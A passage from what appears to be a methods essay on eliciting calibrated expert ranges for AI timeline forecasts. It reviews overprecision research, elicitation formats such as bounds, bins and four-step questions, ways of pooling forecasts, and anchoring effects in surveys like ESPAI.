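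The objection doesn't much help someone who uses the range as a probability, because their plan will be equally wrong whether the expert was overconfident or trying to be helpful. Suppose officials read the laundry researcher's 2030 to 2050 as an 80% range and plan for a 10% chance of arrival before 2030. If ranges like hers contain the true value only 50% of the time, and the misses are split evenly between early and late, the chance is 25%.

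The reason matters more to survey designers. Telling an overconfident researcher how the officials will use her numbers won't make her less confident. But if a researcher narrows her range to be helpful, the same explanation might lead her to report what she really believes. A question format that gives her less reason to narrow it could also help.

### From trivia to AI dates

Several of these causes should be at least as strong for AI timelines. Each milestone is reached only once, and researchers have few comparable ones to recall. A confident date also impresses people today, while the error may not be discovered until 2050. Quick feedback might help, but it isn't enough by itself, since currency forecasters can check their forecasts the next day and still had hit rates of 40% to 56%.

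Expertise could even lower the hit rate. McKenzie and colleagues' experts could give narrower ranges than novices without a lower hit rate because their midpoints were closer to the truth. If knowing a lot about AI makes researchers give narrower ranges but doesn't bring their dates any closer to the truth, their hit rate will be lower than that of novices. McKenzie and colleagues report that Yates and colleagues found something similar with stock prices, where graduate students in finance made very similar forecasts to undergraduates but were more overconfident.

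The degree of overprecision is much harder to carry over to AI forecasts. People answer factual questions from memory, but for some AI questions they can extrapolate from years of test scores. Those questions are more like Budescu and Du's stock price forecasts, where the errors were slight. Soll and colleagues suggest that seeing the data leads people to think about how much outcomes vary, which should reduce overprecision without removing it. Forecasters have no such record for the date of human-level AI, so the stock price results are less reassuring there.

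An analyst also cannot repair the dates by multiplying every range by a standard factor. If the laundry researcher's range is 40% as wide as it should be, stretching it evenly around its midpoint gives 2015 to 2065, which begins eight years before she answered the question. Stretching her waiting times of 7 and 27 years by the same factor on a logarithmic scale gives about two and a half to 74 years, or roughly 2026 to 2097. The upper ends of the two corrected ranges differ by more than thirty years, and trivia experiments cannot show which correction is better.

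Errors in AI forecasts are also likely to be correlated. A person who is wrong about the height of a mountain may still be right about the number of computers shipped, so her hits and misses on trivia partly average out. But if AI progresses faster than researchers expect, many milestones will arrive before the ranges they gave. Experts with a 44% hit rate on trivia could therefore find that nearly all their AI ranges hit or nearly all miss.

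## Which ways of asking produce better ranges?

An analyst who knows that experts' ranges are too narrow can widen them after the survey. Doubling every range is quick, needs nothing more from respondents and can't lower the hit rate. A new way of asking should ideally offer something that widening can't, such as midpoints closer to the truth or ranges that are widest where the expert knows least.

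A question that only makes ranges wider could still be useful for AI dates. An analyst can't work out from trivia experiments how far to widen a range for the laundry robot, so it would help if the researcher gave a wider one to begin with. In a comment quoted in the blog post *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), the psychologist Jon Baron calls narrow ranges a psychological problem. He doesn't expect any mathematical method to fix it consistently, but thinks some psychological manipulations might help a lot.

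### Two bounds instead of one range

The smallest change is to split the request for an 80% range into two questions. The expert first gives a number that she is 90% sure is below the true value, then one that she is 90% sure is above it. These numbers are the ends of her 80% range.

Soll and Klayman found in 2004 that people were less overprecise when they gave the lower and upper bounds separately. According to Mandel and colleagues, their explanation is that people draw on more evidence when they have to think about each end separately. Dorst and Mandelkern cite a comparison in which people's 80% ranges contained the true value 39% of the time when they gave the range as a single answer and 57% when they gave two bounds.

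That closes a bit less than half of the gap to 80%. If errors follow a bell curve and the midpoints are equally good, the separate bounds must have been about one and a half times as far apart as the ends of the single ranges, but they needed to be two and a half times as far apart to reach 80%.

Asking for separate bounds doesn't always help. In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) asked 103 people in Pittsburgh to forecast the city's high temperature one month ahead, both as a single range and as separate bounds, at a 90% level. The separate bounds were 33°F apart on average, though a few extremely wide answers inflated that figure, and the single ranges averaged 24°F. Both formats captured the actual temperature 74% of the time. The actual temperatures all fell between 67°F and 73°F, so people were forecasting nearly the same thing, and the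 result is closer to one test than to 103.

ESPAI's fixed-probabilities questions already ask for the 10% and 90% years separately. Whatever this format adds, half of ESPAI's respondents probably have it.

### Judging a range that already exists

Another approach is to show someone a finished range and ask how likely it is to contain the truth. Hansson and colleagues had 20 students each produce 120 ranges for country populations, at confidence levels of 50%, 75% and 100%. Another 20 students saw the same ranges as statements (for example, that Burma's population lies between two given figures) and rated the probability that each was true.

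If their account of why ranges are too narrow is right, people should be much better at judging a given range than at producing one. Suppose a student recalls four Asian countries, and one of them has a population inside the range she is judging, so she puts the probability at 25%. Proportions in small samples are right or nearly right on average, so the same four countries that would give her too narrow a range give her a reasonable probability.

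In two experiments reported in *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004), Winman, Hansson and Juslin found that overconfidence was "almost abolished" when people judged ranges instead of producing them. People can also have large doubts about their own ranges. In an experiment by Teigen and Jørgensen, described in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, participants gave ranges at confidence levels such as 90%, then put the chance that those ranges were right at levels such as 50%.

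Judging a range changes only the probability attached to it, not its width or hit rate. If a researcher calls 2030 to 2050 her 90% range and then gives it a 50% chance of being right, the analyst has a more realistic probability for that range but still lacks a 90% range.

To get a range at a chosen probability, Winman and colleagues have each respondent judge a series of ranges. A computer shows a range and the respondent gives its probability. The computer then widens the range if her answer is below the target, or narrows it if her answer is above, until her answer matches the target. For an 80% target, the laundry researcher might give 2030 to 2050 a 55% chance, 2028 to 2060 a 70% chance and 2027 to 2070 an 80% chance. Her range would then be 2027 to 2070.

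Haran and colleagues report that this procedure reduced overprecision, but that people went back to giving narrow ranges as soon as someone asked them for a range directly. Welsh and Begg (2018), in *More-or-less elicitation (MOLE)*, note that some overconfidence remains even when people judge ranges. They also cite an experiment by Ferretti and colleagues, who found little benefit when the same people produced a range and then judged it.

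### Choosing the bounds before the confidence

Speirs-Bridge and colleagues built a simpler procedure on a similar idea in 2010. It has four steps:

1. The expert gives the lowest value she realistically expects.
2. She gives the highest.
3. She gives her best guess.
4. She states how confident she is that the truth lies between her lowest and highest values.

In the usual format, the expert is given a confidence level and has to find a range to fit it. In this format, she chooses the bounds first and then states how confident she is in them. A researcher who doesn't know what "80% sure" means in years can still give a range that seems realistic, and then judge it as if someone else had proposed it.

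In three studies combined, with 21, 24 and 34 experts, ranges converted to an 80% level contained the true value 68.1% of the time. That is about 12 points below the 80% target, but far better than the managers and currency forecasters did with their 90% ranges.

The conversion is necessary because one expert may state 60% and another 90%, and an analyst can't compare or score their ranges until they are at the same level. If $L$, $B$ and $U$ are the lowest value, best guess and highest value, and $C$ is the stated confidence, the simplest rule is

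$$L_{80} = B - (B-L)\,\frac{0.8}{C}, \qquad U_{80} = B + (U-B)\,\frac{0.8}{C}.$$

Suppose the laundry researcher gives 2030, 2038 and 2050, and says she is 60% confident. The analyst multiplies both distances from 2038 by 0.8/0.6, or four thirds, and gets an 80% range of about 2027 to 2054.

This rule assumes that width grows in proportion to confidence, as it would if she spread her probability evenly on each side of her best guess, with none beyond a fixed limit. Extended to 100%, the rule implies she is certain that the robot will arrive between late 2024 and 2058, which she never said. If her probability instead tails off like half a bell curve on each side, the 80% range is about 2026 to 2056. The difference is small here, but it grows when the stated confidence is low. If she had said 40%, the simple rule would put the lower end of her range in 2022, the year before she answered. The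 hit rate of converted ranges therefore depends partly on which rule the analyst chooses.

The four steps may also not fully explain the 68%. In one of Welsh and Begg's experiments, 20 students and members of the public followed almost the same procedure, giving a minimum, a maximum, a best guess and then their confidence. They were 67% confident on average, but their ranges contained the true value only 37% of the time. They answered almanac questions, while Speirs-Bridge and colleagues recruited experts, and people may answer differently when asked for a "minimum" and "maximum" rather than "realistic" bounds. Still, the 30-point gap shows that people who choose their own confidence level can be badly overconfident.

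### Spreading probability over bins

Haran and colleagues wanted to stop people from overlooking extreme outcomes. They divided all possible answers into bins, such as "50–59°F" and "60–69°F", with open-ended bins for anything lower or higher. Participants gave the probability that the truth lay in each bin, and they couldn't continue to the next web page until the total was 100%.

To get a 90% range from these answers, the analyst starts with the most probable bin and adds neighbouring bins until the next one would take the total past 90%. She then takes only as much of that next bin as she needs to reach 90%.

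The Pittsburgh residents also did this for the temperature forecast. In a larger experiment, 334 people estimated the years in which 16 American presidents were first elected, using direct 90% ranges for half and ten-year bins for the rest. This is the better test because it has many different true answers. The last column below gives a rough estimate of the hit rate if an analyst stretched the direct ranges to the same average width as the bin ranges, assuming errors followed a bell curve.

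| Question | Direct 90% range | 90% range from bins | Direct range, stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature in a month | 74% hits, 24°F wide | 88% hits, 32°F wide | 87% hits |
| Presidents' election years | 54% hits, 18 years wide | 77% hits, 36 years wide | 86% hits |

There is no evidence in these numbers that the bins did more than widen the ranges, and the midpoints were no closer to the truth. Big misses are more common in practice than under a bell curve, so stretching the ranges would probably have achieved less than 86% for the presidents, but it's hard to argue that it would have done much worse than the bins.

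The extra width was probably worth having, though. Under the interval score, the bins added an 18-point penalty for width. If that width was split evenly between the two ends, the 23% of ranges that still missed were off by about nine fewer years. At 20 points a year, that alone reduced the penalty for misses by about 40 points per range, averaged over all ranges.

The width of the bins also affects the ranges people give. In a third experiment, on temperatures in Washington, bins raised the hit rate from 29% to 74%. But people who saw 20 bins gave some probability to only 6.4 of them on average, against 4.2 for people who saw ten. They would have needed about twice as many of the narrower bins to cover the same range of temperatures. Five-year bins for an AI milestone may therefore produce narrower ranges than ten-year bins.

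### Do people who fill in bins become less sure?

Hu and Simmons, in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* (2022), noticed that Haran and colleagues had measured confidence by the width of a range but got the range differently in each group. Someone looking at ten empty boxes may feel obliged to put 2% in a few that she considers impossible, which would widen her range without making her any less sure of her answer.

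Hu and Simmons therefore ran ten experiments in which everyone answered the same questions about confidence. Participants predicted, for example, how many points a football team would score. The experimenters randomly assigned them to fill in bins, give a 90% range or do neither. Everyone then estimated the chance that their best guess would be within five points of the result.

Filling in bins usually raised confidence, although the researchers had expected the opposite. In one experiment, 583 football fans guessed within five points of the correct answer 38% of the time, but on average put the chance at 60%. Filling in bins raised the stated chance by about four percentage points compared with doing neither task. In two experiments on basketball scores, the increase was about five percentage points. An experiment on preferences, such as pizza or pasta, showed no effect, and bins did not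 significantly reduce confidence in any of the ten experiments.

Hu and Simmons think allocating probabilities reinforces people's first guesses. Most participants put more than half of their probability into the three bins nearest their guess, and may then have taken this as confirmation that the guess was right. Participants who ticked the bins they thought possible, without giving probabilities, did not become more confident.

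In the basketball experiments, some participants first ticked the bins they considered possible and then assigned probabilities. More than 60% of them gave some probability to a bin they had left unticked.

Like Haran and colleagues, Hu and Simmons got wider ranges from bins in most of the experiments where they checked. But the interpretation that bins make people less sure did not hold, at least for the online participants they tested. Haran and colleagues also claimed that the effect of bins carried over to later direct ranges, which were 21 years wide for people who had already used bins and 16 years wide for people who had not. Hu and Simmons could not replicate this carry-over effect in a cleaner test.

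The interpretation matters less for a survey than for psychology. Analysts use the probabilities in the bins, so if small probabilities that respondents don't believe in bring the hit rate closer to 90%, they make the forecast more useful. But if hundreds of researchers put 2% in a bin for "next year" only because the bin is there, the survey will misleadingly report a 2% chance of arrival next year that none of them believes in.

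Hu and Simmons also found evidence that the width of a range is a poor guide to confidence. They let the football fans bet a small bonus on their guesses. The correlation between betting and the width of a direct 90% range was −0.05, so people with narrow ranges were hardly more willing to bet than people with wide ones. For ranges from bins, the correlation was −0.11. Answers to direct questions about confidence were more closely related to betting, with correlations of 0.28. This is a point in favour of the four-step procedure, which includes such a question.

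### Repeated "more or less" choices

Welsh and Begg's procedure doesn't require respondents to come up with any estimates. Someone other than the respondent first sets a very wide starting range. The computer then repeats these steps ten times:

1. It draws two values at random from the range.
2. The respondent picks the value that she thinks is closer to the truth.
3. She rates her confidence in that choice, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty.
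4. If she is certain, the computer removes every value that is closer to the one she rejected.

Suppose the computer offers the laundry researcher 2040 and 2080. If she picks 2040 and is certain, the computer removes every year after 2060 from her range. If she picks 2040 with 70% confidence, the range stays the same, and the computer records a best guess 70% of the way from 2080 to 2040, which is 2052. Her final best guess is an average of such values. Her final range is every year she never ruled out, so it should contain the true year every time.

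Welsh and Begg compared this with direct questions about the minimum and maximum, which should also produce 100% ranges.

| Task | Participants | Hit rate, direct questions | Hit rate, "more or less" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting circles on a screen | 31 students | 22% to 27% | 85% |
| General knowledge | 60 students and others | 37% to 39% | 72% |
| Forecasts 7 and 28 days ahead | 158 oil-industry staff | about 75% | about 93% |

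The gains are large, but in the circles task the "more or less" ranges were also much wider. They averaged 264 circles wide, compared with averages of 72 to 84 for the direct ranges. The starting range of 0 to 400 would always have contained the right answer, because every screen showed between 100 and 300 circles.

The procedure also improved people's best guesses, which had a correlation of 0.64 with the true number of circles, while the direct answers had almost none. Welsh and Begg suspect that people answering directly either found the task extremely hard or weren't trying. In a follow-up experiment, people gave a minimum and maximum for the same screen ten times, with other screens in between. Ranges from the lowest minimum to the highest maximum had a hit rate of 89%, compared with 91% for the "more or less" choices. Asking repeatedly may therefore account for most of the benefit,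 although the direct version took 17 minutes and the choices took three.

The general-knowledge result is harder to apply to AI. For ten of the 15 questions, the experimenters set the starting range from zero to either two or five times the true answer, which nobody can do for an unknown date. The other five questions had percentages as answers, so everyone knew the limits were 0% and 100%. For these questions, the gap between stated confidence and hit rate was 20 points with "more or less" choices, compared with 18 and 25 points with the two direct formats.

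The oil-industry experiment is the most relevant of the three because professionals forecast real quantities, such as share prices, oil prices and temperatures. In the American sample, the improvement was about 17 points at both horizons. In the British sample, it was 17 points at seven days and 27 at 28 days. Welsh and Begg could not compare the ranges' widths directly, so the forecasts may have been better or only wider.

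The procedure's main weakness is that participants may be unable to capture the true value if the starting range is too narrow. In this experiment, the American sample's starting range for the price of silver was so narrow that some participants could not have captured the true price. Welsh and Begg saw the problem within weeks, dropped the question and widened the range for the British sample. The same mistake with an AI milestone might go unnoticed for decades.

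### Training and feedback

Unlike warnings, practice can help if people learn the results. *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions* (2004) reports that forecasters were overconfident at first but improved significantly after feedback, without simply resorting to extremely wide ranges. Most of the improvement came from learning how noisy the data were. This is better than widening every range equally because it makes ranges wide where they need to be.

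More practice doesn't always produce this improvement. Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2004), in *Probability Intervals and Sample Constraints*, trained 26 people on the incomes of 136 fictional companies, giving half of them 272 trials with feedback and the other half 544. The group with more practice got significantly more of the incomes right afterwards, but its ranges were no better calibrated, and both groups remained overconfident. A simulation in which people recall five companies at a time fitted both groups' hit rates best, although it did not explain why the groups' ranges differed in width.

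Prims and Moore, in *Overconfidence over the lifespan* (2017), conclude that a lot of practice reduces overconfidence when the feedback is immediate and unambiguous, but that people rarely get such feedback in life. The auditors' detailed training may be one reason their ranges did so well.

ESPAI sends a questionnaire to thousands of busy people and has little chance to train them. LEAP could train its panellists more easily, since they answer questions every month and some of those questions resolve soon. Panellists could see how often their ranges for next year's test scores contained the actual result before giving a range for the laundry robot. This might teach them how much short-run AI results vary, but it's unclear how much that would help them estimate a date decades away.

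### One milestone in three formats

Once the survey has defined the laundry task and what counts as feasible, the rest of the question could take any of the forms below. The invented answers differ because the same person may well answer differently depending on the format.

| Format | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate bounds | Give a year so early that there is only a 10% chance the task becomes feasible before it. Then give a year so late that there is only a 10% chance it becomes feasible after it or never. | 2030; 2050 |
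| Four steps | Realistically, what is the earliest year the task could become feasible? What is the latest? What is your best guess? How confident are you, in percent, that the true year lies between your earliest and latest? | 2030; 2050; 2038; 60% |
| Bins | Divide 100% among these periods: 2023–2027, 2028–2032, 2033–2042, 2043–2062, 2063–2102, later or never. | 5%; 15%; 35%; 30%; 10%; 5% |

If the researcher's probability is spread evenly within each bin, her bins give an 80% range from 2029 to 2082.

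Asking for two bounds takes the fewest answers, but the expert has to imagine a 10% chance for each one. The four-step method uses everyday language for the first three steps and asks for a probability only in the last. Bins take six percentages that must add up to 100%. A "more or less" version would need ten choices and ten confidence ratings, or 20 responses in all. In Welsh and Begg's general-knowledge experiment, people took 39 seconds per question to give a minimum, maximum, best guess and confidence, and 90 seconds to make the "more or less" choices. At that pace, ten milestones would take about six and a half minutes with the first method and 15 minutes with the second.

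The formats also differ in how they handle the possibility that the robot is never built. Suppose the researcher thinks there is a 30% chance of this. In the first format, she can't give any year as her upper bound, because for every year she thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the robot won't exist by then. In the four-step format, she can honestly give a range with 60% confidence, but an analyst who converts it to 80% will invent an upper year that she doesn't believe in. With bins, she can put 30% or more in the last one.

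ESPAI's fixed-years questions are already close to a coarse set of bins, because probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead divide the future into four periods, the last of which includes "never". More bins would show more of each expert's probability curve, but they would also show the expert more years, which could sway the answers.

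## Does giving a range make the best guess more accurate?

Many readers of timeline surveys want a single date, so ranges help them only by making that date more accurate. Ranges might do this by improving each researcher's own guess or by helping an analyst combine everyone's guesses.

### Thinking about the ends first

The four-step procedure asks experts for their lowest and highest values before their best guess. Its supporters hope that this order improves the guess. Suppose a researcher first imagines what would have to go right for a laundry robot to arrive by 2030, and what could delay it until 2050. She then has more to consider when she picks a year in between. If she had started with 2038, she might have considered only the years near it.

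Mandel and colleagues tested this idea in three experiments with a total of 550 American and Canadian adults, and knew of no earlier test. For each of 18 questions, participants gave a lowest value, a highest value, a confidence level and a best guess. The experimenters randomly assigned people to give the best guess either before or after the other three answers.

All the answers were percentages. Six questions were about facts that people could look up online, such as the share of an adult's bones that are in the head. People were told not to look up the answers, but nobody could enforce that, so the other twelve questions were about survey respondents. Six of these asked what share of respondents had got a true-or-false question right, and six asked what share had done something, such as petting a cat in the last three days.

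The table shows how far the best guesses were from the truth on average, in percentage points, with the three experiments weighted by size.

| Type of question | Best guess first | Range first |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that people could look up | 21.5 | 20.3 |
| Share of respondents who knew a fact | 22.1 | 19.5 |
| Share of respondents who had done something | 21.7 | 20.3 |

Errors were smaller when respondents gave the range first, for every type of question in every experiment. However, only one of the nine differences was statistically significant, the one in the second experiment for questions about what other respondents knew. Mandel and colleagues stress the other eight and call for more scepticism about the method.

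That may be slightly too harsh. They sized their experiments to detect a medium effect, so they were likely to miss a small one. When they combined all three experiments, they estimated an improvement of 0.285 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.117 to 0.453). The average error, which was nearly 22 percentage points, fell by about 1.7 points, or 8%. If guesses about dates improved by the same proportion, a researcher who would have been 12 years off would be about 11 years off.

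Even this small gain may partly reflect who was excluded from the analysis. Mandel and colleagues dropped 304 of 854 people for giving too many incomplete answers or best guesses outside their own ranges, and these people tended to score lower on a reasoning test. The final sample had 291 people who gave the best guess first and 259 who gave the range first, a difference that could easily be chance. But if the range-first order confused more of the weaker participants, the people left in that group were slightly better reasoners on average to begin with.

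The experiments could also have underestimated the benefit. People in the best-guess-first group knew they would have to give a range next, and after the first question they had already practised giving one. They may therefore have thought about high and low values before making their best guess. A group that never gave ranges would have been a better comparison.

The participants knew very little about the answers, so they were a little like researchers who have no idea when the robot will arrive. Picking a number from 0 to 100 at random gives an average error of at least 25 points, whatever the truth is, and the participants did only a few points better. But they weren't experts, and their pay didn't depend on accuracy. A robotics researcher can recall many more reasons for an early or late date, so she could benefit more from thinking about both ends of the range, though she may have done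 that long before the survey.

If a survey already collects ranges, asking for the ends before the best guess has little downside. The order had no significant effect on how wide the ranges were, how confident people were in them, or how often they contained the true value. After conversion to an 80% confidence level, the ranges contained the true value between 62% and 67% of the time, so they were still too narrow.

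Adding three questions only to improve the best guess is harder to justify, because another method improved accuracy more with a similar number of questions. Mandel and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people gave four related probabilities and the analysts then adjusted them to be logically consistent. The adjustment improved accuracy by 0.96 standard deviations, more than three times the improvement from adding the three questions.

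Asking for a second guess and averaging it with the first takes only one extra question. Herzog and Hertwig found in 2009 that this improves accuracy more when people first imagine that their original guess was wrong and think about why. *The Psychology of Second Guesses* (2021) reports nine studies with 8,465 people, in which the benefit depended on a small change to the instructions, namely whether people had to say explicitly if their first guess was too high or too low before making another.

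### Averaging dates or averaging probabilities

Suppose two experts give 80% ranges for the laundry robot. One says 2028 to 2034 and the other says 2080 to 2120. An analyst could combine them by averaging the two lower ends and the two upper ends, which gives 2054 to 2077.

The combined "80% range" doesn't overlap with either expert's range. The first expert gives only a 10% probability to all years after 2034, and the second gives only 10% to all years before 2080, so on average they give the combined range a probability of at most 10%.

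The analyst could instead average the experts' probabilities for each year, which produces a combined forecast called a linear pool. If one expert gives a 95% probability that the robot arrives by 2035 and the other gives 1%, the combined probability is 48%.

To see how much the choice matters, suppose that each expert's probability follows a bell curve centred on the middle of her range.

| Method | Median | 80% range |
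|---|---|---|
| Average the dates | 2065 or 2066 | 2054 to 2077 |
| Average the probabilities | 2040 | 2029 to 2113 |

Averaging dates ignores how far apart the experts are. The combined range is 23 years wide because the experts' ranges are 6 and 40 years wide, and it would still be 23 years wide if they agreed on the middle year. The linear pool counts their disagreement as uncertainty. If the two curves have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the variance of the pool is

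$$\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}{2}+\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{4}.$$

The last term comes from the disagreement and accounts for about nine tenths of the variance in this example. The pool's standard deviation is 36 years. Averaging the dates instead gives a standard deviation of nine years.

The methods' best guesses also differ by 25 years. The pool's median is much closer to the first expert's dates because her range is narrower. If both ranges had been 40 years wide, the pool's median would have equaled the average of the two middle dates. Ranges can therefore improve a group's best guess without improving any individual's guess, if people with narrower ranges tend to be closer to the truth. If they are just more overconfident, the extra weight the pool gives them is unjustified.

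*Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) tested the combined ranges on 49 expert panels convened since 2006, on subjects such as volcanoes, sea level and infectious disease. The panels had answered seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. A standard statistical test rejected the averaged quantiles as miscalibrated in 28 of the 49 studies, but rejected the equal-weight linear pools in only two.

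Other researchers have found the opposite with economic forecasts. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) used professional forecasts of American growth and inflation. Averaging quantiles did better than averaging probabilities, whether the pool was overconfident or underconfident.

The best way to combine forecasts probably depends on the experts. If each expert is well calibrated, the linear pool of their forecasts is too wide, and averaging quantiles gives a narrower result. But *Learning to forecast* (2022) notes that a narrower result can be a disadvantage when the individual forecasts are overconfident. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) proposes a compromise between the two methods. For AI timelines, where experts' forecasts can be decades apart and their own ranges are probably too narrow,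 the linear pool looks safer.

### Best guesses from 49 expert panels

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, compared single-number forecasts using the same collection of studies, which covers 530 experts and 580 seed questions. The experts had given 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, which provide both a median and a 90% range.

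Cooke and colleagues used the plain average of the experts' medians as a benchmark, which is what an analyst might do with best guesses alone. They compared it with the median of an equal-weight linear pool, and with the median of a pool that gave more weight to experts who had done better on the seed questions. For each of 570 questions, they divided the benchmark's error by the other method's error, then took the geometric mean of these ratios.

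| Combined forecast | Benchmark's error divided by this error | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the equal-weight pool | 1.46 | 32% |
| Median of the performance-weighted pool | 1.65 | 39% |

The typical error fell from 63% of the true value for the benchmark to 43% for the pool with equal weights and 38% with performance weights. Cooke and colleagues describe these results as reductions of 46% and 65%, but those percentages are how much larger the benchmark's error is than the pool's. With equal weights, the ratio of 1.46 means that the pool's error is 1/1.46, or 68%, of the benchmark's, a reduction of 32%.

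Most of the improvement therefore came from pooling without any weights. The additional gain from weighting is also less certain because the same seed questions set the weights and tested the forecasts. This problem is limited because the weights don't directly reward a median for being close to the truth, but they do reward experts whose ranges fit the answers to these particular questions. Cooke and colleagues also tested the weights on held-out questions, but they scored calibration and informativeness rather than the error of the median.

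The equal-weight result doesn't have this problem, since nobody fitted any weights, but it does vary between analyses. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019), an earlier analysis of 49 studies, reports a ratio of 1.29, or a 22% reduction in error, instead of 1.46.

### Would a better average do just as well?

The benchmark is a plain average, which is easy to beat because a few extreme guesses can distort it. If nine researchers say 2040 and one says 3000, the average is 2136. The median is 2040, and the analyst can calculate it without any ranges.

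Something similar may have happened in a panel of 48 experts for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The experts estimated how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The true number was 200. The medians of both pools were quite close to it, but the average of the experts' medians was 533.

A made-up example from Cooke and colleagues' 2019 paper shows the same weakness without an extreme outlier. Two experts have medians of 1 and 9, with equally wide uncertainty on a logarithmic scale. The average of their medians is 5, while the median of their pooled distribution is 3. But the geometric mean of 1 and 9 is also 3, so an analyst could have got the same answer from the two best guesses alone.

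Cooke's table of errors compares six ways of combining the experts' estimates, but it doesn't include the median of their best guesses or the geometric mean. Some of the 32% reduction probably comes from switching to an average that is less sensitive to extreme answers, but we can't tell how much from the published ratios. Pooling ranges should therefore bring a smaller gain to a survey that already reports the median of its respondents' best guesses.

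The panels also can't show whether giving a range improved an expert's own best guess, because every expert gave a range. The medians in the benchmark came from the same people, answering the same questions, as the distributions in the pool. If thinking about the 5% and 95% quantiles made these medians more accurate, the benchmark already includes that improvement, so the ratio of 1.46 doesn't measure it. To measure it, Cooke and colleagues would have needed similar experts who gave only a best guess.

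Applying these results to a survey like ESPAI requires further caution because the panels were small, mostly four to 20 members, and the experts had gone through a selection process before joining. Analysts often interviewed them individually or brought them together to discuss the questions before answering. Cooke and colleagues advise against measuring uncertainty by mailing a questionnaire to many experts and hoping that enough reply, which is close to what ESPAI does by email. Large surveys may contain more careless answers, which would make it even more important to use an average that extreme answers don't easily distort.

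Pooling also can't remove an error that nearly all the experts share. If one expert's median is 2030, another's is 2050 and the robot arrives in 2040, averaging them cancels the errors. If it arrives in 2026, both medians are too late, and so is any average of them. The linear pool may still give 2026 some probability if the experts' ranges extend that far, but its median will be years too late.

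## How far do wording and starting numbers move AI timeline answers?

A questionnaire can introduce a shared error into experts' answers because they all read the same words and numbers. In ESPAI's 2023 round, asking for probabilities instead of years roughly doubled the forecast time until a 50% chance of human-level AI. Asking about occupations instead of tasks added about 70 years to the forecast.

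### Anchoring

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which an irrelevant number changed people's estimates. Each participant watched an experimenter spin a wheel of fortune, said whether the number it landed on was higher or lower than the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries, and then estimated that percentage. Block and Harper (1991) report in *Overconfidence in Estimation* that the median estimate was 25% when the wheel showed 10 and 45% when it showed 65.

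This is anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they already have in mind or see on the page. The wheel clearly had nothing to do with Africa, but a 55-point difference between the starting numbers still moved the estimates by 20 points.

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start at the anchor and adjust, but stop too soon. In the 1990s Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed instead that people recall evidence that fits the anchor. Someone who considers whether the answer could be 65% thinks of reasons it might be that high, and those reasons are still in her mind when she makes her own estimate.

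If a survey first asks the laundry researcher whether the robot will arrive before or after 2080, she might start at 2080 and not move far enough towards the present. Or the question might remind her of times when robots failed to pick up socks. Either way, she would give a later date than if the question had mentioned 2030, so a later date alone can't show which explanation is right.

### Does writing down a best guess narrow the range?

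An expert's own best guess could also be an anchor. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that this is partly why ranges are too narrow. The researcher thinks of 2038, moves a few years in each direction and stops too soon. If so, writing down the best guess first should make her range narrower, or at least no wider.

Welsh and Begg report that Russo and Schoemaker (1992) found the narrowing, while Block and Harper (1991) and Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson (1999) found the opposite.

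Block and Harper asked people to give ranges for quantities they were unlikely to know, such as the area of Singapore. Some gave only a range, and others wrote down a best guess first. A third group saw a best guess that another participant had written. In one experiment, some people made a best guess without writing it down. The table shows how often the ranges contained the true value across five experiments.

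| Before giving the range | Hit rate of 50% ranges | Hit rate of 90% ranges |
|---|---|---|
| No best guess requested | 35% | 34% to 35% |
| Kept own best guess in mind | not tested | 35% |
| Wrote down own best guess | 42% to 47% | 40% to 45% |
| Saw another person's best guess | 27% to 33% | 31% to 35% |

Writing down a guess raised the hit rate by up to 12 points, but keeping it in mind made no difference. Block and Harper suspect that people who see their own guess on paper realise how little they know. Some participants rated their ability to estimate each quantity on a scale from 1 to 10, and the average was 3.5 after writing a guess and 4.3 without one.

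People who saw someone else's guess rated their ability at 5.1, but their ranges contained the true value no more often than those of people who saw nothing. The middles of their ranges also moved towards the other person's guess, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5. This shift may be reasonable, since another person's guess is some evidence, unlike a number on a wheel. But these results suggest that showing experts an earlier survey's date could make them feel better informed without improving their ranges.

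Welsh and Begg point out that Block and Harper used paper booklets, so participants could have answered out of order. In 2008 they and a colleague gave 36 students a circle-counting task on a computer that enforced the order. Ranges averaged 85 circles wide when students gave a best guess first and 100 when they gave only a range. The difference could easily be chance, and the hit rates were similar, at 24% and 27%. This fits Mandel and colleagues' result for width.

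The order probably has little effect on interval width, and the evidence is too mixed to show the direction of any small effect. Survey designers have more reason to worry about the numbers they include in the survey.

### Asking for years or for probabilities

ESPAI randomly gives each respondent either fixed-probabilities questions, which ask for years, or fixed-years questions, which ask for probabilities. The format stays the same for all of a respondent's timeline questions.

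AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used fixed years 10, 20 and 40 years ahead for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The answers below come from Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) and are shown before any curve-fitting.

| Format | Number in the question | Median answer | Middle 70% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 10% chance | 5 years | 2 to 20 years |
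| Fixed probabilities | 50% chance | 20 years | 7 to 50 years |
| Fixed probabilities | 90% chance | 50 years | 15 to 100 years |
| Fixed years | Within 10 years | 10% | 0% to 50% |
| Fixed years | Within 20 years | 30% | 4% to 75% |
| Fixed years | Within 40 years | 50% | 10% to 95% |

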